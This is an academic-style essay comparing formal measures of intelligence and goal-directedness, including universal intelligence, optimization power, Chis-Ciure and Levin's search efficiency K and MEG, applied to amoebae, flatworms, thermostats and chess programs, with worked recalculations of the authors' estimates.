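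Another option is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and the limit may exclude too few machines. By Leike and Hutter's calculations, a rigged machine may need only ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The translator that lets an ordinary machine run the rigged machine's programs has to include the policy the rigged machine favours, so it is longer for an elaborate policy than for a simple one. A limit on translators would therefore be weakest against machines that favour very simple behaviour, such as doing nothing.

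Researchers can still agree on one machine by convention, and everyone would then calculate the same ranking. But the ranking would depend on which machine they chose, unlike a ranking of people by height, which is the same in metres and feet.

Removing the weights doesn't help either. Without them, one agent would rank above another if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens across all computable environments, because whenever one agent does better in some environment, the other does better in a different one.

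### Success against difficulty

A tester can report an agent's success at each level of difficulty instead of adding the results into a single score. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention this as an alternative to weighting. The separate results give more information than a single score because they distinguish an agent that is excellent at easy tasks from one that is mediocre at everything.

However, it doesn't remove the reference machine if difficulty means program length. Here are the average rewards of agents A and B at each length:

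| Program length | A, machine 1 | B, machine 1 | A, machine 2 | B, machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

On machine 1, A is better at the simple task and B at the more complex ones, but on machine 2 the reverse is true. A tester could avoid using program lengths by defining difficulty as the share of people who fail a task, but that would make humans the standard again.

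The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo developed before universal intelligence, reduces the problem by carefully selecting its questions, which are letter sequences like those in an IQ test. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12. Each question has one explanation that is much simpler than any other, so changing the reference machine is less likely to change the right answer. The complexity score also counts how long a program takes to run, which makes it computable. Legg and Hutter mainly criticize the C-test for being passive, since the subject's answers don't affect what comes next.

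*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that simple environments have too much influence on $\Upsilon$. It argues that environments with programs of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments need longer programs. The 100-bit threshold depends on the machine that runs the programs, since Leike and Hutter describe how, for any chosen limit, there is a machine on which every program is longer.

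### A test for the machine kingdom

*Measuring Cognitive Abilities of Machines, Humans and Non-Human Animals* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda, 2012) proposes a field called universal psychometrics. Its subjects form the "machine kingdom", which contains any individual or collective, whether artificial, biological or hybrid. Examples include a single amoeba, an aggregate of 100,000 amoebae, a cleaning robot and a person with a calculator.

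Two of these researchers had already designed a test for such subjects. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted it to work for any biological or artificial system, now or in the future. They call it an anytime test because the tester can stop at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. It differs from Legg and Hutter's definition in several ways:

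- It uses only environments that distinguish between agents, which excludes a world that pays everyone the same.
- It starts with very simple environments, then makes them more or less complex depending on how the subject performs.
- It starts at a very fast pace and slows down if the subject does badly.
- The score reflects how far the subject gets in complexity and speed. It isn't an average over all environments.

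Starting the test with short intervals saves time. Suppose the test allows a millisecond for the first action and doubles the interval after each failure. After 20 doublings, the interval is about 17 minutes, which is long enough for an amoeba that keeps the same heading for nine minutes. All the earlier rounds together also take about 17 minutes. A test that started with year-long intervals would take much longer to find the right pace for a robot.

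A tester has to choose how long the subject can see the problem, as well as the pace of answering. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo cite a chimpanzee named Ayumu, who could remember the positions of the numerals 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds. Many people struggle to remember the position of even one after so short a display. A test with displays this short would rank Ayumu above most people, but a test with longer displays might not.

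The two versions of the test also weigh speed differently. In the 2010 version, a slow agent loses points even if it solves the same problems as a fast one. The 2013 definition takes the agent's best score over all settings, so the amoeba can have as much time as it needs. Both rules are defensible, but they may rank the same agents differently.

In 2013, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo examined whether a single test could serve every subject, and described five levels of difficulty for the tester. At the easiest level, the tester knows the agent, its rewards, the communication channel, and the right speed and resolution. Each further level removes some of this knowledge, first the speed and resolution, then the channel, then the rewards. At the fifth level, the tester doesn't even know which part of the environment is the agent.

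They think universal tests are feasible in restricted settings, such as simple virtual worlds, where the tester has some of this knowledge. Even there, a test that every agent can take may measure the wrong thing. They believe this is why one prototype failed to rank people clearly above a learning program.

### What would an amoeba work for?

To give *Dictyostelium* one of Legg and Hutter's environments, a tester has to decide what counts as an action, an observation and a reward. In a small chamber with an inlet on each side, the action could be the side the cell crawls towards, the observation a harmless chemical, and the reward food. In the alternating game, the cell would get food only by going to the opposite side from last time. At nine minutes per action, 100 rounds would take 15 hours.

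Food is an awkward reward because the amoeba also navigates by it. If food enters on the left, its chemical traces draw the cell to the left, where the next reward won't be. If the tester releases food on the side where the cell should go next, the cell can find the correct side just by following the traces. Supplying food evenly through the chamber would avoid both problems, but it's not clear that the cell could connect the meal with its earlier movement.

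The value of the reward also changes during the test. A starving cell follows cyclic AMP, so the tester could use that as the reward instead, but a chemical that attracts a cell isn't necessarily a reward in Legg and Hutter's sense. The cell may always crawl towards cyclic AMP but never change its behaviour to get more.

A score of zero would be even harder to interpret than usual, because the amoeba may not value the reward. Legg and Hutter point out a similar ambiguity in animal experiments, where the animal has to find out what the task is before it can solve it, so the score measures both abilities together.

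The chess program, by contrast, has clear inputs and outputs but no input for reward. A tester could write an interface that translates a maze into a chess position whose best move corresponds to the way out. But the tester would probably have to solve the maze to write the interface, so the program's score would include the tester's work. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that their rule for interfaces isn't enough here, since even a faithful translation may take a lot of computation.

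### Whose goal is it?

When the tester sets the rewards, an agent's score measures how well it adopts the tester's goals. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 °C gets the full reward in an environment that rewards every hour at 20 °C. It gets nothing in an otherwise identical environment that rewards every hour at 10 °C, although it controls the temperature equally well in both. The programs that define the two environments differ by a single number, so neither environment is likely to have a much larger weight than the other.

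This makes universal intelligence a reasonable measure for learning programs, whose designers want them to pursue whatever goal they are given. It suits cells and animals less well because they already have their own goals. Levin's scale measures how far an agent's own goals reach, so an agent with one large fixed goal could score high on it and low on Legg and Hutter's measure.

The tester could instead reward the agent for achieving its own goal. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest inferring an unknown agent's goals from its habits and the changes it resists. But the score then depends on the tester's interpretation, and a generous enough interpretation gives anything a perfect score, even a stone if its goal is taken to be lying still.

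Legg and Hutter concede that reward is strictly "an interpretation of the state of the environment" and that the universe contains no rewards for particular agents. They note that in humans the interpretation happens inside the agent, as when a burn hurts. They still don't want to let an agent control its own reward, because the perfect agent would award itself the maximum. They suggest that a more accurate model would have a third part, a goal system that observes the environment and assigns rewards, but someone still has to specify it. They also joke that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if the standard were survival or number of offspring.

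An amoeba's skill at finding food comes mostly from evolution, whereas a program may have acquired its skill by practising. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) accounts for this difference by defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two chess programs start with the same knowledge and play the same number of games, the one that improves more counts as more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it. Chollet also argues that tests should compare general AI with humans and give it similar built-in knowledge. This makes sense for AI meant to resemble people, but it deliberately makes humans the reference point, and no one knows how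 to match an amoeba's built-in knowledge to a person's.

### Agents inside their environment

Legg and Hutter treat the agent as separate from its environment and exchanging signals with it. Their measure ignores how much computation the agent uses, because they don't think efficiency belongs in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could reason as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

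Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, object that real agents have limited time and memory, and that an agent built to maximise Legg and Hutter's measure would compute for ever without taking an action. They change the model in three steps:

1. They limit how much the agent can compute and store between one action and the next.
2. They put the agent's memory and code inside the environment, which can then alter or destroy them.
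3. They let the environment carry out the agent's computations as well. A separate time limit is no longer necessary, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets.

After the third step, the agent's value is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is now the agent's state at time $t$, including its code and memory, and $\pi_{<t}$ is its history before then. $\rho$ is the probability that the environment turns this history into a particular next state. The utility $u$ scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of each moment, where the weights sum to 1. Among initial programs up to a chosen length, the best agent is the one with the highest value. The length limit represents how many bits the programmers are willing to write, and it applies only at the start.

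Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart, so the agent may have to detect and avoid them. Suppose each of the first 1,000 steps has a weight of 0.001. An agent whose heart lasts 250 steps then scores 0.25, and one with equal chances of lasting 100 or 900 steps scores 0.5.

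This is closer to the amoeba's situation, since the same chemistry governs both the cell and its surroundings. It also removes the need for separate action and observation channels. But the utility is still defined from outside, and the agent need not represent it. If the goal is survival, a block of four live cells in an empty part of the grid gets a perfect score because it never changes.

The choice of $\rho$ also brings back an earlier difficulty, because Orseau and Ring define it as a weighted mixture of all possible environments, which depends on how someone chooses the weights. They also allow $\rho$ to be an accurate model of the real world. That avoids choosing weights, but the test then no longer covers many environments.

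An environment that can read an agent's code can treat that agent differently from all others. Orseau and Ring point out that for each agent there is an environment that always gives it zero reward and gives every other agent the maximum. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. The formula also doesn't keep the agent separate from its surroundings once the agent starts running. The agent's heart may drift away from the original square, and Orseau and Ring leave open which part of the computation is then the agent.

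## Can agents be compared by how much search they save?

An agent that pursues a goal well wastes little effort on dead ends, so one can measure its skill by how many times longer blind trial and error would take to do as well. This doesn't require a tester to hand out rewards, and it gives a plain ratio for any kind of agent. But someone has to decide what counts as blind trial and error for an amoeba, a flatworm or a chess program, and the score can depend more on that decision than on the agent.

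### How unlikely is the outcome?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed an early version in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). One lists every possible outcome, ranks them by the agent's preferences, and finds the share that are at least as good as the outcome the agent reached. Optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

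An agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. A cleaning robot that ends up on its charger scores 13.3 bits if the floor is divided into 10,000 squares.

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely without the agent, which they rarely are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the share of outcomes that are at least as good with the probability of getting one of them if the agent doesn't act. If the floor slopes and a switched-off robot would roll onto the charger one time in four, reaching the charger scores only 2 bits.

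The score depends only on the result, not on the work done to reach it. A person who knows the code of a three-digit lock and a person who tries codes at random all afternoon both find the one setting in 1,000 that opens it, so both get about 10 bits. Several commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the score leaves out the number of trials, the time and the resources used. One imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads. It gets about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then uses the whole output of a star to check that the coin is gone. Yudkowsky didn't equate raw bits with intelligence either. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also takes into account the resources used and the variety of tasks.

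Another reader compared two tasks. The first is to write ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. The second is to write ten million digits that play as a pleasant song when a computer reads them as a music file. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but the task is much harder for a person. Yudkowsky replied that the first task only looks easy because people immediately think of a short program for it. A searcher that could only submit random strings and learn whether each one qualified would find it harder than the song. He is right about that searcher, but this means optimization power is a poor guide to how hard a task is for anyone who can do more than guess at random.

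Optimization power also does not measure how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely by default and have values of 0, 10, 90 and 100 to an agent. Plan A always gets the 90, which scores 1 bit. Plan B gets the 100 six times in ten and the 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.2 bits. B scores higher, although its average value to the agent is 60 and A's is 90.

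*Optimisation Measures* (2023) lists six formal requirements that would exclude results like this one, and proves that only rescaled versions of expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, meet all six. It also describes an alternative by Scott Garrabrant that gives up one of them, the requirement that the score of an uncertain result be the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. For results better than the default, Garrabrant's measure is the smallest change in the default probabilities that would do at least as well:

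$$OP_G = \min_{q\,:\;E_q[u]\,\ge\,E_a[u]} D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $p$ is the default distribution, $E_a[u]$ is the average value that the agent's action achieves, and $D_{KL}$ measures in bits how far another distribution $q$ is from $p$. Plan A now sensibly scores higher than plan B, with 0.67 bits against 0.04. But using the formula requires knowing how much the agent values each outcome, and for an amoeba we have to infer even the order of its preferences from its behaviour.

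### How unlikely is the policy?

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), compare policies instead of outcomes. They ask how likely a randomly drawn policy is to do at least as well as the agent's own. In simplified notation,

$$g = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[L(\pi) \le L(\pi_G)\big]$$

$\pi_G$ is the policy that the agent's program $G$ carries out, and $\xi$ is the distribution from which the random policies are drawn. $L$ is the expected loss, which is low for a policy that achieves the goal. The expectation is over all the worlds the agent might be in, so a single lucky result doesn't raise the score.

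Suppose a robot has to turn left or right at each of ten junctions, and only one route leads out. If the random policies choose each turn by tossing a coin, one in 1,024 gets out, so a robot that gets out scores 10 bits. Kosoy and Appel suggest giving more weight to policies with short programs. If the route out alternates left and right, several short programs will find it. If those programs have 1/64 of the total weight, the robot scores only 6 bits.

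This deals with the ten million identical digits, because a randomly drawn short program has a fair chance of printing them. However, the score then depends on the reference machine, as it does under Legg and Hutter's measure.

Kosoy and Appel's theory doesn't require a fixed boundary between agent and environment. It locates an agent by finding where the physical universe runs the agent's source code. This suits a chess program but not an amoeba, which has no source code.

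### Systems that return to a target

Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a purely physical account of optimization. An optimizing system moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. Flint's first example is a short program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at 1.414. A satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after being knocked off course.

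By this definition, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system. *Defining optimization* discusses such cases as "boring optimization", since most people are interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive. If the valley has a million equally weighted positions and one lowest point, the ball ends up in one position out of a million, which is about 20 bits of optimization, with or without a robot whose goal is to get it there.

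Flint distinguishes the two systems by their robustness, meaning the variety and size of the disturbances they can absorb. A barrier across the slope stops a ball rolling by itself, but a capable robot lifts the ball over it. Flint also asks whether a microscopic change would give the system a different target. Changing a few memory registers would give the robot a new target, but the ball would need a different valley. A tree is an intermediate case, because growing leaves of another shape would take the same genetic change in all its cells.

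These questions apply to any substrate, but they don't produce a single ranking. A robot may cope with someone moving the vase it is carrying but break down after a tiny change to its own circuits, while a tree keeps growing upward after losing several branches. Saying which is more robust requires listing the disturbances and deciding how much each one matters.

### Putting a price on the search

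Chis-Ciure and Levin measure the effort needed to reach a goal, which optimization power leaves out. They first describe a problem space, $P = \langle S, O, C, E, H \rangle$, where $C$ stands for constraints, not program length. The table gives their two examples.

| Element | Meaning | Amoeba | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, $S$ | Configurations the system can be in, including starting points and goals | Activity in about 500 patches of the cell's outer layer | Densities of different cells and the voltage along the body |
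| Operators, $O$ | Elementary moves, each with a cost | Bursts of actin that push out a 3 µm protrusion about every 15 seconds | Cell division, migration and specialisation |
| Constraints, $C$ | Moves that are physically impossible | Protrusions that would tear the membrane | Rules about which end grows a head |
| Evaluation, $E$ | How good a state is | Energy used per unit of distance | Difference in length-to-width ratio from uninjured worms |
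| Horizon, $H$ | Steps of look-ahead | About 1 | About 22,000 |

Search efficiency is then

$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

where $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's expected cost of reaching a goal state and $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the expected cost for a searcher that picks at random among the allowed moves. Both have to work under the same constraints and pay the same price for each move. An agent that does no better than chance has a $K$ of 0, and every further unit means a tenfold saving.

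For the three-digit lock, random guessing takes 1,000 tries on average. The person who knows the code needs one try and has a $K$ of 3. Someone who works through the codes in order from 000 needs about 500 tries and has a $K$ of 0.3. The random guesser has a $K$ of 0. All three have the same optimization power. More generally, if each blind try is an independent draw and the agent itself needs $n$ tries,

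$$K \approx 0.30 \times OP - \log_{10} n$$

so $K$ is optimization power in different units, less a charge for the agent's own effort.

The formula assumes that the agent always reaches its goal eventually. A dog that stays pressed against a fence forever counts as needing an infinite amount of search. So does an agent that gets permanently stuck one time in a hundred, because a single infinite value makes the average infinite.

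### How much search does an amoeba save?

In Chis-Ciure and Levin's first estimate, a *Dictyostelium* cell has to reach food 100 µm away, about ten cell lengths. They take the blind time from the rate at which cells spread out when they wander at random, a coefficient $D$ of 30 to 40 µm² per minute:

$$\tau_{\text{blind}} \approx \frac{L^2}{D} = \frac{10{,}000}{40}\ \text{to}\ \frac{10{,}000}{30}\ \text{minutes} \approx 15{,}000\ \text{to}\ 20{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

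Chis-Ciure and Levin give 100 seconds for a cell that follows a chemical gradient. The saving is a factor of 150 to 200, so $K$ is between 2.2 and 2.3. They note that another common version of the formula, with $2D$ in place of $D$, would lower $K$ by only 0.3, and conclude that such changes often leave the order of magnitude the same.

Further calculations, which are not in the paper, show that other inputs matter more. Covering 100 µm in 100 seconds means crawling at 60 µm a minute, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of 3 µm protrusions every 15 seconds. Even if the cell advanced by the full length of every protrusion, it would cover only 12 µm a minute and need 500 seconds.

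The blind time also leaves out the size of the dish. On an endless line, a random walk takes infinitely long on average to reach a given point, because some walks go the wrong way for a very long time. The average is finite only if something, such as the wall of a dish, keeps the walker nearby. Suppose the food is a patch 20 µm across in the middle of a round dish 2 mm across, and the cell starts 100 µm from the centre. A blind cell would need three to four weeks on average to reach the food, but a cell following the gradient would crawl the same short path as before.

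| Assumption changed | Blind search (seconds) | Cell (seconds) | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000–20,000 | 100 | 2.2–2.3 |
| $2D$ instead of $D$ | 7,500–10,000 | 100 | 1.9–2.0 |
| Cell crawls 12 µm a minute | 15,000–20,000 | 500 | 1.5–1.6 |
| Cell crawls 10 µm a minute | 15,000–20,000 | 600 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Dish 2 mm across | 1.7–2.3 million | 100 | 4.2–4.4 |

Making the dish ten times wider again would add about 2 to $K$. The amoeba beats a random walk under all of these assumptions, but by a factor that ranges from about 25 to more than 20,000. Changing the size of the dish has the largest effect on this factor.

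### How much search does a flatworm save?

The second estimate concerns flatworms that lose their heads in barium and grow new ones that tolerate it. Chis-Ciure and Levin take their figures from an experiment by Emmons-Bell and colleagues. About 83 per cent of the worms lost the front of their bodies within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and the tolerant heads were complete by day 37. Roughly 2,700 genes differed in activity between the new heads and normal ones.

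Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires a joint change in ten of those genes. The number of ways to choose ten from 2,700 is

$$\binom{2700}{10} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{27}$$

They let each of 100,000 stem cells try one combination every 30 hours, the time a cell takes to divide. Trying every combination once would take $5.6 \times 10^{22}$ rounds, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$ seconds. The worm took 37 days, or $3.2 \times 10^6$ seconds, so

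$$K = \log_{10}\frac{6 \times 10^{27}}{3.2 \times 10^{6}} \approx 21$$

They call this a minimum because more genes may be involved and because cells also regulate proteins after the genes are expressed.

But the ten genes are a supposition, and they account for nearly all of the result. Fields and Levin described the same adaptation as a change in only a handful of genes. Repeating the calculation with smaller numbers gives the following values, which are not in Chis-Ciure and Levin's paper:

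| Genes that must change together | Time for blind search | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ years | 21.3 |

If two genes were enough, the worm would be barely faster than chance. The estimate also assumes that exactly one combination works. If one combination in a million worked, $K$ would fall by 6.

I think the choice of searcher is a bigger problem than the number of genes. Blind search throws away every partial success. Imagine instead a searcher that changes one gene at a time and keeps any change that helps. This comparison, too, is absent from the paper. With 100,000 cells and 2,700 genes, each round can test every single-gene change about 37 times over. The searcher could therefore find one helpful change per round and all ten in ten rounds, which is 300 hours. The worm took 888 hours, so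 against this searcher it scores

$$K = \log_{10}\frac{300}{888} \approx -0.5$$

The worm spent some of those 888 hours building the head after it had found a solution. Counting only the 15 days before new tissue appeared raises the score to about −0.1.

The ten-round searcher beats blind search only if single changes help on their own. If the ten changes do nothing until all of them are in place, it has no partial success to keep. The experiment doesn't show which is the case. Blocking one ion channel, TRPM, removed the worms' acquired tolerance, so that channel is necessary, but changing it might not help without the other changes.

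All the cells also have to adopt each helpful change by the next round. If a change can spread only by cell division, one cell needs about 17 divisions to produce 100,000 descendants, which takes three weeks. Ten changes in a row would take about seven months, and the worm's $K$ would be 0.8. Fields and Levin would then be right that flatworm cells turn over too slowly for variation and selection to explain the recovery, but the worm would be ahead by a factor of six, not $10^{21}$. A $K$ of 21 therefore distinguishes the worm from pure chance but not from simple selection, because the estimates of $K$ against simple selection fall on both sides of zero.

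### Does K correct for difficulty?

Chis-Ciure and Levin write that $K$ is "automatically normalized for task difficulty", because the blind cost and the agent's cost both grow with the size of the problem space. They do both grow, but at different rates. In a corridor $L$ cells long, a random walker that starts at the closed end needs $L^2$ steps on average to reach the other end. The direct route takes $L$ steps. A perfect agent therefore has

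$$K = \log_{10}\frac{L^2}{L} = \log_{10} L$$

A perfect agent, which walks straight ahead, scores 1 in a corridor of 10 cells and 3 in a corridor of 1,000, although the longer walk takes no more skill. An agent that takes ten times as many steps as necessary scores 2 in the long corridor, which is higher than the perfect agent's score in the short one.

One could instead compare the agent with the best possible searcher, using $\log_{10}(\tau_{\text{agent}}/\tau_{\text{best}})$. This measure doesn't involve blind search, and it is 0 for the perfect agent and 1 for the wasteful one, however long the corridor is. But it requires knowing $\tau_{\text{best}}$, which is obvious for a corridor but unknown for a flatworm in barium.

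Values of $K$ also can't always be added. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe $K$ as additive across independent stages, provided that the savings at each stage multiply. The stages of a journey don't meet that condition, because the steps taken in each stage add. Crossing two 10-cell corridors, with a door that shuts between them, takes a blind walker 200 steps and a perfect agent 20. $K$ is 1 for each corridor, but it is also 1 for the whole trip, rather than 2. Values of $K$ do add for separate kinds of saving on the same trip. A robot that takes a tenth of the steps and uses half the energy on each one reduces its total energy use by a factor of 20. Its $K$ is 1.3, the sum of 1 for the fewer steps and 0.3 for the lower energy per step.

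### Choosing the blind searcher

Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipate much of this criticism. They write that $K$ is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search, and that it holds only relative to a stated problem space. Their example is a small circuit of 10,000 neurons and a million synapses. A random walk could move through its connection strengths, firing rates or sequences of nerve impulses, and each choice gives a different $K$. They consider it a virtue of $K$ that researchers must state such choices to use it. This is a fair defence, because the paper gives its inputs and anyone can redo the flatworm estimate with three genes instead of ten.

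Their examples break the rule, though. They describe the amoeba's states as patches of the cell's outer layer, but calculate $K$ for a walk across a dish. They describe the flatworm's states as cell densities and voltages, but calculate $K$ for combinations of genes. They also present $K$ as a saving in physical work, but use seconds in both estimates.

The two blind searchers also differ in kind. The amoeba is compared with a living amoeba that has no gradient to follow, because $D$ comes from tracking real cells, and a real cell holds its heading for minutes at a time even without a gradient. Its $K$ therefore measures how much the gradient helps. The flatworm is compared with an imaginary process that shuffles genes. The flatworm's $K$ of 21 and the amoeba's $K$ of 2 therefore don't show that flatworms search better than amoebae.

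Comparisons within one problem space are much safer, because the blind cost cancels:

$$K_1 - K_2 = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_2}{\tau_1}$$

If two amoebae cross the same dish in 500 and 1,000 seconds, their values of $K$ differ by 0.3 whichever blind searcher is used as the baseline, so one could just as well compare the times directly. The choice of blind searcher affects the comparison only when the agents face different problems, and in that case there is no agreed way to choose one.

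With software, one also has to decide whether to count the computation done before acting as search. Suppose a chess position allows a forced mate in three, there are 30 legal moves at each turn, and the opponent's replies never vary. A player who moves at random and starts again after each failure needs 27,000 attempts on average. A program that needs one attempt has a $K$ of 4.4. But if the program first examines every line five half-moves deep, it looks at about 24 million positions. The random player sees five positions per attempt, or 135,000 in total, so the program's $K$ is −2.3 when counted in positions. Real programs skip most lines, but the sign of $K$ can still depend on what one counts. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Deep Blue, which its programmers had to build only once but which had to search afresh in every game.

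People tend to use a human baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky observed that people give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could never find it. Using random search as the baseline avoids that bias but requires a default distribution, which is hard to specify. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called finding this distribution "the entire problem". For example, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the default has to reflect that difference before anyone can judge how much the agent contributed.

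Building a default also means removing the agent and leaving everything else in place. A comment on *Optimisation Measures* points out that this requires first deciding what counts as part of the agent. For the flatworm, Chis-Ciure and Levin removed whatever coordinates the choice of genes, but kept the 100,000 stem cells, their rate of division and the list of 2,700 genes that respond to barium. If narrowing 138,026 gene sequences down to those 2,700 is part of the worm's skill, the blind searcher shouldn't have the list, and $K$ rises from 21 to about 38.

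## How do we decide what an agent's goal is and where the agent ends?

Most measures of goal-directed capacity need a goal and a boundary, and the observer usually supplies both. The flatworm's search efficiency depends on what counts as part of the worm, and the thermostat's reach in time depends on how the observer words its goal. The goal is easier to settle than the boundary, and several researchers have tried to infer it from behaviour. Their tests rule out some bad guesses, but the observer still has to choose which variables to examine.

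### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as having a goal when doing so helps predict its behaviour. He called this the intentional stance. The observer assumes that the system has beliefs and desires, and works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. The observer could instead predict the behaviour from the laws of physics, which Dennett called the physical stance, or from how the system is designed to work, which he called the design stance.

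The intentional stance is useful when playing against a chess program. Nobody can trace the currents in its processor during a game, but a player can predict that it will take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win. The stance doesn't help predict the path of a falling stone. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the parabola directly.

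Dennett's criterion applies to any substrate and allows for degrees, but it doesn't provide a number. To get one, researchers have to choose a baseline that predictions based on the goal should beat.

### Is a goal a better guess than chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal with random choice. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and can smell which one it is. To calculate its MEG for the goal of getting cheese, an observer does the following:

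1. Assign a utility to each outcome, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.
2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does.
3. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats every option as equally likely.

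As a formula,

$$MEG_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*}\ E_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log_2 \pi^*(D) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy, $\pi^*$ ranges over the most random policies for utility $U$, and $n_D$ is the number of options at decision $D$. The term $\pi^*(D)$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ assigns to the agent's choice, given what the agent knew. For a single decision, each $\pi^*$ chooses option $d$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u(d)}$, where $u(d)$ is the option's expected utility. At $\beta = 0$ all options are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best option becomes more likely.

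Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction has $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives the two options weights of 2 and 1/2, or probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The mouse's score is

$$0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.72 + 1 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because random movement explains its behavior just as poorly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such an agent a negative score instead.

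Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the MEG score, because the observer chooses the best $\beta$ each time. If the observer instead fixed $\beta$ at 1, a perfect mouse would score 0.82 bits with utilities of +1 and −1, but 0.97 bits with utilities of +2 and −2. An agent scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so a chess program has zero MEG for goals about the weather.

For the amoeba, suppose again that food lies in one of twelve directions, and that the cell heads in the right direction or one of the two next to it, with equal odds. If utility is the cell's progress towards the food, its MEG is about 1.8 bits per turn. If any of those three directions counts as complete success, its MEG is 2 bits. A thermostat that always switches its heater correctly scores 1 bit per reading, which is the most that two options allow, while the amoeba gets about half of its possible 3.58 bits. The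 amoeba therefore ranks above the thermostat in bits but below it as a percentage of the maximum. As with empowerment, a finer set of actions raises that maximum.

The score also adds up over decisions. An agent that makes the 80 per cent choice ten times scores 2.8 bits, more than an agent that makes one perfect choice. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, and a longer task provides more evidence. MEG is therefore a poor measure of skill unless the tasks being compared have the same length.

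### What MEG found in a simulated world

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent started in one top corner and had to reach the other while avoiding a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushed it an extra square towards the cliff. The agent scored 2.4 nats for the true reward when it moved at random 10 per cent of the time, and 0.2 nats when it did so 50 per cent of the time (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

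They then enlarged the goal from one square to four and tested an optimal agent for each size. They calculated each agent's MEG for the true reward and used a neural network to search for the utility function that best fitted its behaviour.

| Size of goal, in squares | MEG for true reward, in nats | MEG for fitted goal, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
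| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies would succeed by luck. The score for the fitted goal stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. "Reach the nearest squares" therefore predicts its path better than the true reward does, even though the agent is optimal for that reward. An observer who didn't know the reward would infer too narrow a goal.

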